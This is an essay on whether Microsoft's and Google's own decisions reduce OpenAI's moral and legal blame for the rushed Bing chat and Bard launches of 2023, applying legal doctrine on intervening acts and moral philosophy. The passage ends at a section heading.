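# Do the free choices of Microsoft and Google reduce OpenAI's blame for the Bing and Bard rush?

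## The ChatGPT launch, the Bing and Bard releases, and the rule on intervening acts

The artificial intelligence company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict which words come next, and it can answer questions, draft essays or correct computer code. Within ten weeks, Microsoft had announced a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing, and Google had announced one called Bard. Critics soon spoke of a rush, meaning that the two companies released their chatbots sooner, and with less review, than their earlier practice would have allowed.

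OpenAI moved first, but Microsoft and Google made their own decisions, which raises the question of how far those decisions reduce OpenAI's share of the blame. In law, a *novus actus interveniens*, or "new intervening act", is a later act by someone else that, in a court's judgment, ends the first actor's responsibility for what follows. Moral philosophers argue about the same kind of case. Nobody has asked a court to decide this question for OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, so applying the legal tests to them is reasoning by analogy.

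### Timeline, November 2022 to March 2023

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI put ChatGPT online, free of charge, as a "research preview". In the launch post OpenAI (2022) asked for users' feedback and warned that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It had a million users within five days, far more than OpenAI's staff had guessed, according to an account that the software developer Willison (2023) quoted.
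- 21 December 2022: The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Chief executive Sundar Pichai was moving teams onto new AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, which relayed the story. The fear was that people would turn to ChatGPT instead of Google Search, as SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) explained the next day.
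- 23 January 2023: OpenAI (2023) announced a new multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, which had already invested in 2019 and 2021. In its own announcement Microsoft (2023) undertook to deploy OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products.
- 6 February 2023: Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, announced Bard. It ran on a small version of LaMDA, a language model that Google had unveiled two years before. "Trusted testers" got it at once, and Pichai promised it to the public "in the coming weeks".
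- 7 February 2023: Microsoft (2023) launched Bing chat as a limited preview with a waiting list, on an OpenAI model that it described as more powerful than ChatGPT. The "race starts today" in search, chief executive Satya Nadella told the audience, as reported by Goldman (2023), in *The 'Race Starts Today' in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*.
- 8 February 2023: Reuters pointed out a factual error in Google's advertisement for Bard. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day.
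- 14 to 17 February 2023: A New York Times columnist had a disturbing two-hour conversation with Bing chat. Three days later Microsoft limited the length of conversations.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, which the headline over the report by Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, described as "still limited". Microsoft then confirmed that Bing chat had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, according to the magazine Fortune (2023), which means since the day of its launch.
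- 21 March 2023: Google began to admit members of the public in the United States and Britain who signed up for Bard, as it announced in Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback*.

### The public failures of Bard and Bing

Bard's first failure came in a Google promotional video, before the public could use the chatbot. Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope, which launched in 2021, with taking the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken that picture in 2004, as Fortune (2023) explained. A Google spokesperson told the magazine that the error showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting with its trusted outside testers that week, after the video's release.

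Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 9 percent at one point. The sentence about a telescope was only part of the reason for the $100 billion loss. Reuters (2023) also cited a Google event the same day that "failed to dazzle" and investors' worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. When Google opened Bard in March, it admitted that Bard could present false information with confidence, and gave an example in which Bard got a houseplant's scientific name wrong. Google also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, a month after Microsoft had done so for Bing.

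Microsoft had stranger trouble with Bing chat, which repeatedly insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, and then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's public radio report *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023). The chatbot also told Kevin Roose, the New York Times columnist, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Roose admitted to pushing the chatbot out of its comfort zone and came away "deeply unsettled".

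Microsoft blamed long conversations in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, its review of the preview's first week. It said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes picked up the tone of the user's messages. It also reported that 71 percent of users had given the AI-written answers a thumbs up. To shorten conversations, Microsoft limited users to 5 exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. It announced the limits in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, and OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates them to 17 February.

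Whether Microsoft tested Bing enough is disputed. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing* (2023) that it had worked with OpenAI since late summer 2022 on "red team" tests of GPT-4, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, and had then run many more rounds on Bing itself before the preview. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such faults "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president in charge of search, spoke of a handful of cases among a million testers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said in a WHYY article that this was not a responsible way to release a product to so many people, but he granted that a company which tried to foresee every conversation might take so long that competitors would undercut it.

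Scott's defence is hard to accept in full. Mehdi conceded that Microsoft had not expected people to hold hours-long personal conversations with Bing, but a tester could have held one in an afternoon. Microsoft's description of its testing, last updated in April 2023 after the bad publicity, is good evidence that tests took place. But it includes no comparison with the time Microsoft had spent on earlier products, and the charge of a rush depends on that comparison.

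### Which harms are at issue

"Blame for the rush" can mean blame for several different harms, and OpenAI's connection with each is different.

The most obvious harm is bad answers to users, including falsehoods, insults, and a conversation that kept a columnist awake at night. OpenAI's connection to this harm differs between the two products. Bard ran on Google's own model, so OpenAI can have contributed to its errors only by giving Google a reason to hurry. But OpenAI built and supplied the model behind Bing, so it would have some connection with Bing's insults even if ChatGPT had never existed.

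Weaker safety review is a separate harm because it exposes users to extra risk without their knowledge, whether or not anything goes wrong. The press later reported that Google had gone ahead despite warnings from its own staff, and Microsoft despite warnings from OpenAI.

Another harm is a faster AI race in general, which OpenAI described at the time. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report on the model, uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this danger as one reason for spending six months on safety work before it launched GPT-4, although Bing's testers had by then been using an early version for five weeks. The harm is spread across society and over years, so it is very difficult to trace to any one launch. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a "Code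 Red" memo about Google's Gemini models (Fortune, 2025). By then, decisions by a great many companies had intervened between the ChatGPT launch and the state of the race.

The rivals' own losses, above all Alphabet's $100 billion, are the weakest ground for a complaint against OpenAI. Google wrote and published the advertisement itself. The law does not ordinarily compensate a company because a competitor made it look slow, and few people would call that a moral wrong either.

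### But-for cause, legal cause and the unlocked car

A driver parks in the street and leaves the key in the car. A thief takes the car and, hurrying to get away, hits a pedestrian. The injury would not have happened if the driver had taken the key, so the driver's carelessness is a but-for cause of it. Building the car was also a but-for cause, but nobody thinks the factory should pay for the injury.

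Because there are so many but-for causes, courts then ask which of them should count as grounds for responsibility. Those that do are called legal causes, or "proximate causes" in American usage. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law for the public, describes this second step as an evaluative judgment in which judges often consider common sense and policy.

The rule on intervening acts belongs to the second step. The simplest form of the rule is that the first wrongdoer is not responsible for harm that follows another person's later act if that act is independent and weighty enough. Lawyers say such an act breaks the "chain of causation". The British judge Lord Reid warned against reading too much into the phrase in a passage quoted at the start of *Third Party Intervention in Tort*. He said it has never been the law that human action always breaks the chain.

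Courts have decided the case of the car both ways. The Minnesota Supreme Court once applied a strict rule to a driver whose passenger moved the car without permission and hit a pedestrian: if an act does harm only through another person's distinct wrongful act, the last act is the proximate cause. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, followed a similar rule in 1916 but abandoned it in *Ross v. Hartman* (1943). In that case, an employee had violated a local ordinance by leaving a truck in a public alley with the key in the ignition, and within two hours an unknown person had driven it away and run someone over. The court later repeated in *Schaff v. Claxton* that even without an ordinance, leaving a car unlocked could be a legal cause of the accident in some circumstances.

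English judges were less generous to the victim's family in *Topp v London Country Bus (South West) Ltd* (1993). A thief took one of the company's minibuses at about eleven at night and very soon afterwards killed Jacqueline Topp, who was cycling home from work, according to the judgment on BAILII, a free case-law database. The Court of Appeal held that the company owed no duty of care to the victim of a thief's driving. This is different from holding that the thief broke the chain of causation, because a company with no duty has committed no legal wrong for a later act to interrupt.

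The rule has two competing tests. One is voluntariness, under which the later act ends the first actor's responsibility if it was free, deliberate and informed, a stricter standard than being intended. The trade magazine Commercial Motor reported an early example in 1915, after soldiers had meddled with an unattended lorry. The owners' side argued that the damage came from "the conscious act of volition of a third person", and that cases about children were different because children did not act with the same awareness.

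The other test is foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the first actor's position would have expected harm of this kind. If a careless driver injures someone and a doctor then makes an ordinary mistake in treating the injury, the driver usually remains liable for the added harm, because medical treatment and its normal mishaps are to be expected after an accident.

The tests conflict when an act is both deliberate and easy to foresee. CLIC gives the example of a decorator who leaves a client's door unlocked. A thief chooses to walk in, but the decorator is still liable because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out. At first sight, the replies of Microsoft and Google also seem both deliberate and foreseeable. Large companies with expert staff decided on them, and competitors can be expected to respond to a hugely popular product.

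Still, the car is an imperfect analogy for the chatbots. The driver gives the thief a means of doing harm, whereas OpenAI gave Google only a motive. That is provocation in the narrow sense of an act that gives a rival a strong reason to respond without forcing or deceiving it. Microsoft received both a motive and the model itself. The thief also commits a crime, while no court has found anything unlawful in the release of Bing chat or Bard.

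Even but-for causation is less certain than it looks. The "code red" reports are good evidence that ChatGPT changed Google's plans, but Google announced Bard only a day before Microsoft's launch. Fortune (2023) reported that week that both companies seemed to be acting in haste and that it was unclear which was reacting to the other. Microsoft had begun work on GPT-4 months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT may have brought the Bing launch forward without being the reason Bing got a chatbot.

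Popular accounts tend to leave this out. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* (2025) says that OpenAI "accidentally started an arms race" and that ChatGPT "forced" Google to declare its code red. Taken literally, "forced" would mean that Google did not act voluntarily, so its choice would not reduce OpenAI's blame, though "accidentally" would partly excuse OpenAI. But neither word is evidence of what the companies knew or what choices they had.

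### Legal liability and moral blame

Liability is an obligation that a court imposes, such as paying compensation. It requires a claimant, a kind of harm that the law recognises and, in a negligence case, a duty of care. In *Roberts and Another v Bettany and Another* (2001), the English judge Lord Justice Buxton treated whether a third party's acts had ended the defendant's liability as a question of law, not simply of fact. On his approach, the court must be satisfied that those acts were enough to clear the defendant.

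Blame is a judgment that someone acted badly and deserves criticism for it. It does not require a claimant, it comes in degrees, and it depends heavily on what the person knew and intended. Blame and legal liability do not always go together. One may think the bus company in Topp's case was careless and still accept that it legally owed the family nothing. Likewise, OpenAI could deserve some blame for the rush without being liable to anybody. The legal cases are useful here because judges have had to give reasons, over many decades, for holding one person responsible for what another chose to do, though the cases do not settle what OpenAI deserves morally.

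Both inquiries also assume that the first actor did something wrong. OpenAI released a free product with a published list of its faults, and many people see nothing wrong with that. If they are right, OpenAI has no blame that its rivals' choices could reduce. If OpenAI was at least partly at fault for the launch, people disagree about how those choices affect its responsibility. One view is that Microsoft and Google ended OpenAI's responsibility for the results by choosing freely and knowingly. Another is that OpenAI remains responsible for any reaction that a reasonable company in its position would have expected. A third is that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google can each be fully responsible for the same harm, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among them.

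## The view that the rivals' free choices end OpenAI's responsibility

Anyone who wants to clear OpenAI can draw on the well-developed theory in *Causation in the Law* (1959, revised 1985), by the Oxford legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They argued that when judges and ordinary people look for the cause of a harm, they usually stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act. If Microsoft's and Google's decisions were acts of that kind, those two companies caused the rush and OpenAI did not, however much ChatGPT affected their timing.

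### Why the search for a cause stops at a free choice

Suppose a doctor finds arsenic in a dead man's body. The arsenic explains the death, but an investigator will still want to know how it got there. If the man's wife put it in his dinner, the search normally ends with her. The investigator could go further back, to the shop that sold the arsenic or the quarrel that made her want him dead, but few people would call either the cause of death. Hart and Honoré called a deliberate act "a barrier and a goal" in such inquiries, meaning that people trace a death back to the act but not past it.

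The same thing happens when people trace consequences forward. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. If a breeze then spreads the flames, he has caused the forest to burn down. But if the flames are about to go out when somebody else, acting independently, pours petrol on them, that person has caused the forest fire. The cigarette is still a but-for cause, but the man who threw it is not responsible for the forest fire.

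Hart and Honoré appealed to self-respect to explain why a choice has this effect when a breeze does not. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, quotes their worry that respect for persons would weaken if people could not see themselves as "the separate authors of the changes we make in the world". If a crime were equally the act of everyone who had influenced the criminal, it would hardly be the criminal's own.

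Each of the three conditions can fail:

- An act is not free if the person did it under a threat, in an emergency or out of duty. If a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots back and kills the hostage, the gunman remains responsible for the death.
- An act is not deliberate if it was a reflex, an accident or mere carelessness.
- An act is not informed if the person was mistaken about what they were doing. A nurse who injects poison in the belief that it is medicine does not relieve the poisoner who filled the syringe.

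Hart and Honoré's full formula for criminal law adds two conditions to the three adjectives. The later person must intend "to exploit the situation created by the first" and must not be "acting in concert with him". *Causing trouble* (2007), a New Zealand blog post on criminal law, reproduces the formula.

Hart and Honoré also distinguished causing harm from giving someone a reason to do it, and both from giving someone an opportunity. A reason has its effect only if the other person considers it and decides to act on it. An opportunity has even less influence, because it doesn't give the other person a reason to act. Courts sometimes make a person pay for providing an opportunity, as with the decorator who left a client's door unlocked, but Hart and Honoré regarded this liability as only "quasi causal".

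Hart and Honoré were similarly strict about people who urge others to commit crimes. An instigator causes the other person's act only by using "threats, lies or authority", according to a passage that the English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams quoted in *Finis for Novus Actus?* (1989). Someone who takes a bribe or follows advice acts "in consequence of" the instigator's conduct, which Hart and Honoré treated as a different and looser causal connection. Williams thought it clearer to say that the instigator may be a cause in fact in both cases, but that the law should hold the instigator to account only for the threats, lies or authority. On either account, OpenAI's defenders can accept every report that ChatGPT alarmed Google's management and still deny that this kind of influence makes OpenAI responsible for what Google did next.

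### R v Kennedy (No 2) and the syringe

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, adopted this reasoning in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who wanted something to help him sleep. Bosque injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because it thought a jury could treat the handover and the injection as one transaction.

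The House of Lords had to decide when someone who supplies a drug is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely takes it and dies. It answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." The Court of Appeal repeated this answer in *Benjamin Luke Field v R*.

Lord Bingham reasoned that criminal law generally assumes that people have free will. It makes exceptions for the young, the vulnerable, and people who act under duress, from necessity, by mistake or because of a deception, but the prosecution did not argue that any of these applied to Bosque. He could choose whether to inject himself, and he knew what he was doing. Lord Bingham also quoted Glanville Williams, who wrote that one person may urge another to do something, say that it will pay, and make it much more likely to happen, without causing the other to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil.

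The Lords went further and overruled an earlier case, *Rogers*, in which the defendant had held a belt around a man's arm while the man injected himself. Lord Bingham left room for cases in which two people act together to give an injection, as the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Lisa Marie Keen* (2008) records, but the exception is narrow. Keen had bought heroin with a friend, found the syringes and helped prepare the drug. The court quashed her manslaughter conviction because the case against her had rested on the law before *Kennedy*.

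*Kennedy* is an attractive precedent for OpenAI's defenders because Kennedy contributed much more to Bosque's injection than OpenAI did to Google's release of Bard. He supplied the drug, prepared the dose and handed Bosque the syringe. If he did not cause Bosque to inject himself, it is hard to see how a company could cause a competitor to release a chatbot merely by releasing its own.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critical article on the doctrine, objects that a drug addict craving the next dose is a strange model of free action. That is a fair criticism of the judgment, but it doesn't weaken OpenAI's defence. If Bosque's choice was free enough, then surely a decision that executives made over several weeks, with advice from lawyers and engineers, was too. A bigger difficulty is that Bosque harmed himself, whereas Microsoft and Google exposed other people to their products. *Kennedy*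 is appealing partly because adults may take risks with their own lives, but the users of Bing and Bard had no part in the decision to shorten the review.

The Court of Appeal has since considered the meaning of "informed" in a murder case. Prosecutors alleged that Benjamin Field, who had posed as Peter Farquhar's loving partner, gave him strong whisky in October 2015, secretly intending him to die. Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky, but in 2021 the court held that his decision was not informed, because he believed he was with someone who would look after him. The judges compared him to a weak swimmer who enters the water on a false promise of rescue.

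In April 2026 the Court of Appeal found that its 2021 reasoning had departed from *Kennedy*, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Benjamin Field murder conviction quashed*. Lord Justice Edis said that Field's secret intention "did not change the act", according to Vibe 107.6's *Church warden serving life for murder of university lecturer has conviction quashed*. *Benjamin Field* (Rhodes, 2026) reported on 2 December that the prosecution had since lost an appeal to the Supreme Court and that Field faces a retrial.

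Under the April 2026 approach, a person can make an informed choice without knowing why somebody else wants them to make it. To make an informed choice, Google would therefore have needed to understand Bard, but not what OpenAI hoped to gain from ChatGPT.

### Lord Sumner's rule about strangers

*Kennedy* is a criminal case. The nearest civil authority is *Weld-Blundell v Stephens* (1920), in which a client sent an accountant a letter that defamed two people connected with a company. The accountant's partner carelessly left the letter at the company's office. The manager found it and passed its contents to the people it defamed, who sued the client and won. The client then tried to recover the money from the accountant, but a majority of the House of Lords allowed him only nominal damages.

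Lord Sumner said that if B, "a stranger" to A, "deliberately chooses" to injure C, A is generally not responsible for the injury, even if A is at fault. A may have given the occasion for the harm, but B is "a new and independent cause".

Lord Sumner's sentence suits OpenAI in some ways better than *Kennedy* does. It concerns harm to a third person, and it applies even if the first actor was careless, so OpenAI's defenders need not show that the ChatGPT launch was faultless. If OpenAI is A, Google is B and a misinformed user of Bard is C, the sentence appears to mean that OpenAI is not responsible for the harm to that user.

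But Lord Sumner made an exception for special contracts and relationships, so Microsoft, as OpenAI's investor and customer, may not count as a stranger. The manager also chose the disclosure that did the damage, since he meant the defamed people to learn what the letter said, whereas Google chose only to release a product that might state a falsehood about a telescope. And courts have held the first person liable, despite Lord Sumner's general rule, when the later act was the very thing the first person should have guarded against, as with the decorator and the thief.

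### Gewirth, Bernard Williams and other people's decisions

Philosophers have reached similar conclusions without relying on the law. In *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981), Alan Gewirth imagined terrorists who threaten to destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth argued that Abrams must refuse, and that if the terrorists then carry out their threat, they, not Abrams, are responsible for the deaths.

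Gewirth based this on what he called the principle of the intervening action. Suppose something A does, or declines to do, leads to C being harmed. A is not morally responsible for the harm if another person, B, acts in between, knows the relevant circumstances, and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Gewirth's real-life example was Martin Luther King, whose critics told him that his demonstrations made him responsible for the riots and deaths that followed. Gewirth replied that the opponents who intervened were responsible.

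Gewirth's version of the principle covers harm done recklessly as well as harm that is intended. OpenAI needs this broader version because Microsoft and Google did not want their chatbots to insult or mislead anybody. OpenAI's defence under this principle gets stronger the worse its rivals behaved. The principle helps OpenAI if the two companies knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, but not if they took reasonable care and were unlucky, or failed to notice the risk.

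A more basic problem with using Gewirth in this way is that neither Abrams nor King has done anything wrong. Abrams refuses to commit an atrocity, and King exercises a right to protest. Their examples are good evidence that other people's wrongdoing cannot make an innocent person guilty, but much weaker evidence that it can clear someone who was already at fault. OpenAI needs the defence only if it was already at fault.

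The British philosopher Bernard Williams objected in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) to the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. In his best-known example, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let nineteen of them go if Jim will shoot one. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Bernard Williams thought it misleading to say that Jim, by refusing, would bring about the deaths through Pedro, because Pedro would be the one killing the captives and each person has a special responsibility for their own actions.

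OpenAI's defenders can build on this by arguing that if OpenAI were responsible for whatever its competitors might do in response, its freedom to release a product would depend on their character. A company could launch a chatbot if its competitors were careful but not if they were reckless, which seems to reward recklessness.

Still, Bernard Williams thought that Jim probably ought to accept the captain's offer, which makes sense only if Pedro's likely choice is a reason for Jim to act differently. Jim, if he refused, would also only be declining to step in, while OpenAI started something. The objection supports giving OpenAI's own conduct the most weight in judging OpenAI, but not ignoring the predictable results of that conduct.

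### The argument applied to Microsoft and Google

The first question is whether Microsoft and Google chose freely. There is no evidence that OpenAI threatened either company, and it had no authority to give them orders. Its launch was a strong provocation, but on Hart and Honoré's theory, giving someone a reason to act still leaves the choice with them. Glanville Williams's description of the rule, as quoted in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, is slightly less favorable to OpenAI because it requires that the later actor not be under "intimidation or other pressure or stress resulting from the defendant's conduct". If commercial pressure counts, Google may not have acted freely. But Glanville Williams probably had personal fear and distress in mind, and a rule that counted commercial pressure would excuse nearly every business decision, since nearly all are made under competition.

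Both releases were plainly deliberate, and each company began with a limited group of users. A hurried plan is still a plan.

Whether the companies were informed depends on what they needed to know. OpenAI did not deceive them about the technology, since it acknowledged ChatGPT's faults in its launch post, and Google had its own experience with LaMDA. If press reports of warnings from Google's staff and from OpenAI are correct, those warnings strengthen OpenAI's defence, because a company that overrides a warning knows the risk it is taking.

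Microsoft probably knew enough for its decision to launch Bing to count as informed, because it knew that it had not fully explored how the system behaved in long conversations. If Kevin Scott was right, in Microsoft's public defence, that no laboratory test could have found Bing's faults, then Microsoft did not know about those faults when it decided to launch. But Bosque's choice counted as informed even though he did not know that his dose would kill him.

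Each company also had staff to review its product and could have delayed its release, and OpenAI did not control either company's decisions. Google had kept LaMDA from general release before ChatGPT, which shows that it could hold a chatbot back. Microsoft could have limited the length of Bing's conversations from the first day.

The remaining condition is that the later decider did not act together with the initiator. Kennedy's defence, for example, would have been weaker if he and Bosque had pushed the plunger together. Google easily meets this condition, since it was competing with OpenAI and ran Bard on its own model. Microsoft's position is less clear, because it had tested GPT-4 with OpenAI and built Bing chat on it.

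The argument also works better for some harms than for others. The two companies are said to have chosen weaker review, so that harm fits the model of a free and informed act well. Bad answers fit less well because the companies accepted them only as a risk. The general acceleration of AI involved so many decisions by so many companies that no single one looks like the point at which OpenAI's responsibility ended.

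Even where the argument succeeds, it clears OpenAI only of responsibility for what its rivals did. *Kennedy* ended the supplier's responsibility for the death, but supplying heroin remained a crime. In Keen's case, the prosecution could still have asked the court to revive a charge of supply. OpenAI would likewise still be responsible for any fault in its own release of ChatGPT.

### Glanville Williams on the costs of the rule

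In *Finis for Novus Actus?*, an article on the causation clause in a draft criminal code for England, Glanville Williams defends the novus actus doctrine. He argues that the last person to make a free and informed decision should bear responsibility for the result, together with any accomplices. He openly acknowledges the drawbacks of this position.

Glanville Williams saw a difficulty for the rule in a variation on *Michael*, an 1840 case. A mother gave a nurse poison, pretending that it was medicine for her baby. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and a small child later gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, because so young a child could not make a responsible choice. Williams imagined instead that the child was a boy of fourteen who wanted to kill the baby. Under the rule, the boy's choice would prevent the mother from being convicted of carrying out the murder,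 although her own plan was no less wicked. Williams accepted that this might seem absurd, but replied that a court could still convict her of attempted murder and punish her just as severely.

That reply makes the rule tolerable by judging the first actor on what she intended and did, whatever happened afterwards. But a critic could use the same approach to blame OpenAI for taking an unreasonable risk with the launch, even if Microsoft and Google were entirely responsible for the results.

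Glanville Williams also noted that the rule has less force in tort, the civil law of compensation for wrongs. If A instigates B to commit a tort, the law regards both of them as causing the harm. A defender can answer that OpenAI did not instigate Google's rush. It did not ask Google to hurry, and it had a strong commercial reason to hope that Google would not. That answer is good for Google but weaker for Microsoft, because OpenAI supplied Microsoft with the model.

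### Moore's charge that the rule is not about causation

The American legal philosopher Michael Moore made a more radical objection in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009). In his view, causation is a physical relation between events, and the law should not invent exceptions to it. People decide for reasons, and reasons are among the causes of decisions. As Simester quotes him, "there is no reason whatever to think" that acts of will are uncaused. A free choice therefore does not stop earlier events from being causes of what follows. On this view, Google's decision to release Bard had causes like any other event, and ChatGPT may well have been one of them.

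Simester agrees with Moore that choices have causes, but asks whether the first actor caused this particular choice. He compares the first actor to someone who drops a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream that later divides in two. Where the ball lands has some effect on its path, but so many currents push it about that the person who dropped it has no control over which branch it takes. An adult's decision likewise depends on countless earlier influences. But if fear of a threat dominates the decision, it is as if the ball had an engine, and the person who made the threat has caused the result.

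The comparison is helpful but does not settle Google's case, because large companies are often more predictable than ping-pong balls, especially when a competitor threatens their main source of income. Simester concedes that free choices can be easy to predict, and he concludes that the rule rests on moral and legal grounds, not on the nature of causation.

That concession need not trouble OpenAI's defenders much, because they are arguing about blame, which is a moral question. But they can no longer defend OpenAI just by saying it did not cause the rush. They have to explain why a free choice should relieve the person who prompted it of blame.

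### Simester's account of why a free choice matters

Simester thinks lawyers are wrong to describe an intervening act as breaking a chain of causation. In a New Zealand case, a man assaulted a woman and left her unconscious on a beach below the high-water mark, where the incoming tide drowned her. The assault and the drowning were separate physical processes, and the court had to decide whether to connect them. It did so because anybody could have expected the tide. On Simester's account, a freak wave would have been a reason not to connect them.

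If Simester is right, OpenAI starts from a better position, because its critics have to justify connecting the ChatGPT launch to what Microsoft and Google did. But Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, doubts that Simester has justified giving up the usual method, which starts from but-for causes. The two methods will often lead to the same answer, since both require a judgement about which later acts should count.

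Simester counts free choices because he thinks people should have control over their own criminal liability, so one person's choice should not be able to make another person guilty of a crime. He illustrates this with *Porter v Honey* (1988), in which an estate agent put up a "For Sale" board on a property, which was lawful as long as it was the only one. A competitor then put up a second board, and magistrates convicted the first agent because there were now two. The House of Lords quashed the conviction because the first agent had acted lawfully and had no control over his competitor.

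This precedent is appealing for OpenAI, which also had no control over a competitor. But Simester says the principle carries less weight in tort, because an order to pay compensation does not stigmatize a person as a conviction does. He gives the example of an attacker who leaves his victim unconscious in a dangerous part of town, where a member of a rival gang finds the victim and shoots him dead. The attacker foresaw that this might happen. Criminal law would not treat him as having killed the victim, but he would typically be liable for the death in tort.

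Moral blame resembles both criminal and tort law. Like a criminal conviction, it condemns a person, which is a reason to blame people only for what they control. But people also blame one another for carelessness and for harm they should have foreseen, as in tort law. The estate agent had done nothing wrong until his competitor put up a second board. The more OpenAI was at fault in launching ChatGPT, the less it resembles him and the more it resembles the attacker who left someone where others were likely to do further harm.

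## The view that a foreseeable reaction leaves OpenAI responsible

In tort law, the gang member's free choice to shoot the victim would do little to excuse Simester's attacker, because the danger of further violence was part of what made it wrong to leave the victim there. OpenAI's critics can likewise accept that Microsoft and Google chose freely, but argue that OpenAI is still responsible because nobody can use as an excuse a reaction they should have taken care not to provoke.

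An English court relied on this principle in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), the case of the decorator and the thief. The decorator's lawyer cited Lord Sumner's rule about strangers. Lord Justice Tucker replied that Lord Sumner could not have meant the rule to cover negligence that consisted of failing to guard against "the very thing that in fact happened". Lord Justice Coulson quoted the passage in the Court of Appeal's 2021 decision in *Rushbond PLC v The JS Design Partnership LLP*.

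Tucker's reasoning is persuasive. If a thief's free choice cleared the decorator, breaching a duty to lock the door would never make anyone liable for a theft. So another person's free choice cannot always end the first actor's responsibility. It is harder to say when it does end it, and whether the ChatGPT launch resembles leaving the door unlocked.

### The American Restatements and the scope of risk

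The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, publishes "Restatements" that set out the rules American courts have developed. They do not bind the courts, but many courts adopt them. The Restatement (Second) of Torts has three sections on the acts of third persons:

- Section 447 deals with later negligence. It does not relieve the first actor if that actor should have realised that someone might behave in this way. Nor does it do so if a reasonable observer would not have found the behaviour highly extraordinary, or if it was a normal response to the situation and not extraordinarily careless.
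- Section 448 deals with crimes and intentional wrongs. These usually do relieve a first actor who merely created the opportunity, unless that actor knew or should have known that someone might take advantage of it.
- Section 449 deals with cases like the decorator's, where the likelihood of the later act is "the hazard or one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent". In such a case the later act does not relieve the first actor, even if it is a crime.

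The Supreme Court of California applied sections 447 and 449 of the first Restatement in *McEvoy v American Pool* (1948), and the second Restatement largely kept their wording.

Section 447 fits the chatbots most closely, since critics usually call the Bing and Bard releases careless at worst. It is also easy to satisfy, because OpenAI need only have realised that a competitor *might* rush. But it applies only if the first actor was negligent, so it cannot show that OpenAI did anything wrong. Another section of the same work, the American Law Institute's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302*, helps show this, because under it an act can be negligent due to the risk that a third person will foreseeably do something harmful in response to it or by means of it.

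The Restatement (Third) dropped the term "proximate cause" and replaced most of this with a single test. The test is whether the harm was of the same general type that made the actor's conduct wrongful (Steenson, 2023). Section 29 contains this test, known as the scope of risk, and section 34 extends it to cases where an independent act or a force of nature also contributed to the harm. Section 19 covers the earlier question of whether the first actor was careless at all. Under that section, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct.

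The Restatement illustrates the test with a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless, and she would not have been hurt without his carelessness. But handing her the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, not because the gun was heavy, so the broken toe is outside the scope of the risk. If she had fired the gun and wounded a visitor, the hunter would have been liable.

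OpenAI's responsibility for the rush depends on what made its launch of ChatGPT careless. If the launch was careless because ChatGPT would tell its own users falsehoods, the rush at Google is like the broken toe, a real consequence of the launch but not the one that made it careless. If the launch was careless because it would push competitors into releasing chatbots before they were ready, the rush is like the gunshot wound, the very consequence that made the launch careless. Critics often move between the two complaints, but evidence that ChatGPT invented facts does not help show that OpenAI should answer for Bard.

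The scope-of-risk test is also limited when applied to chatbots, because the general duty of care in the Restatement (Third) concerns physical harm, and a false statement about a telescope causes none. The test is therefore useful mainly as a way of thinking about blame for the rush.

### The Borstal boys and the balloon

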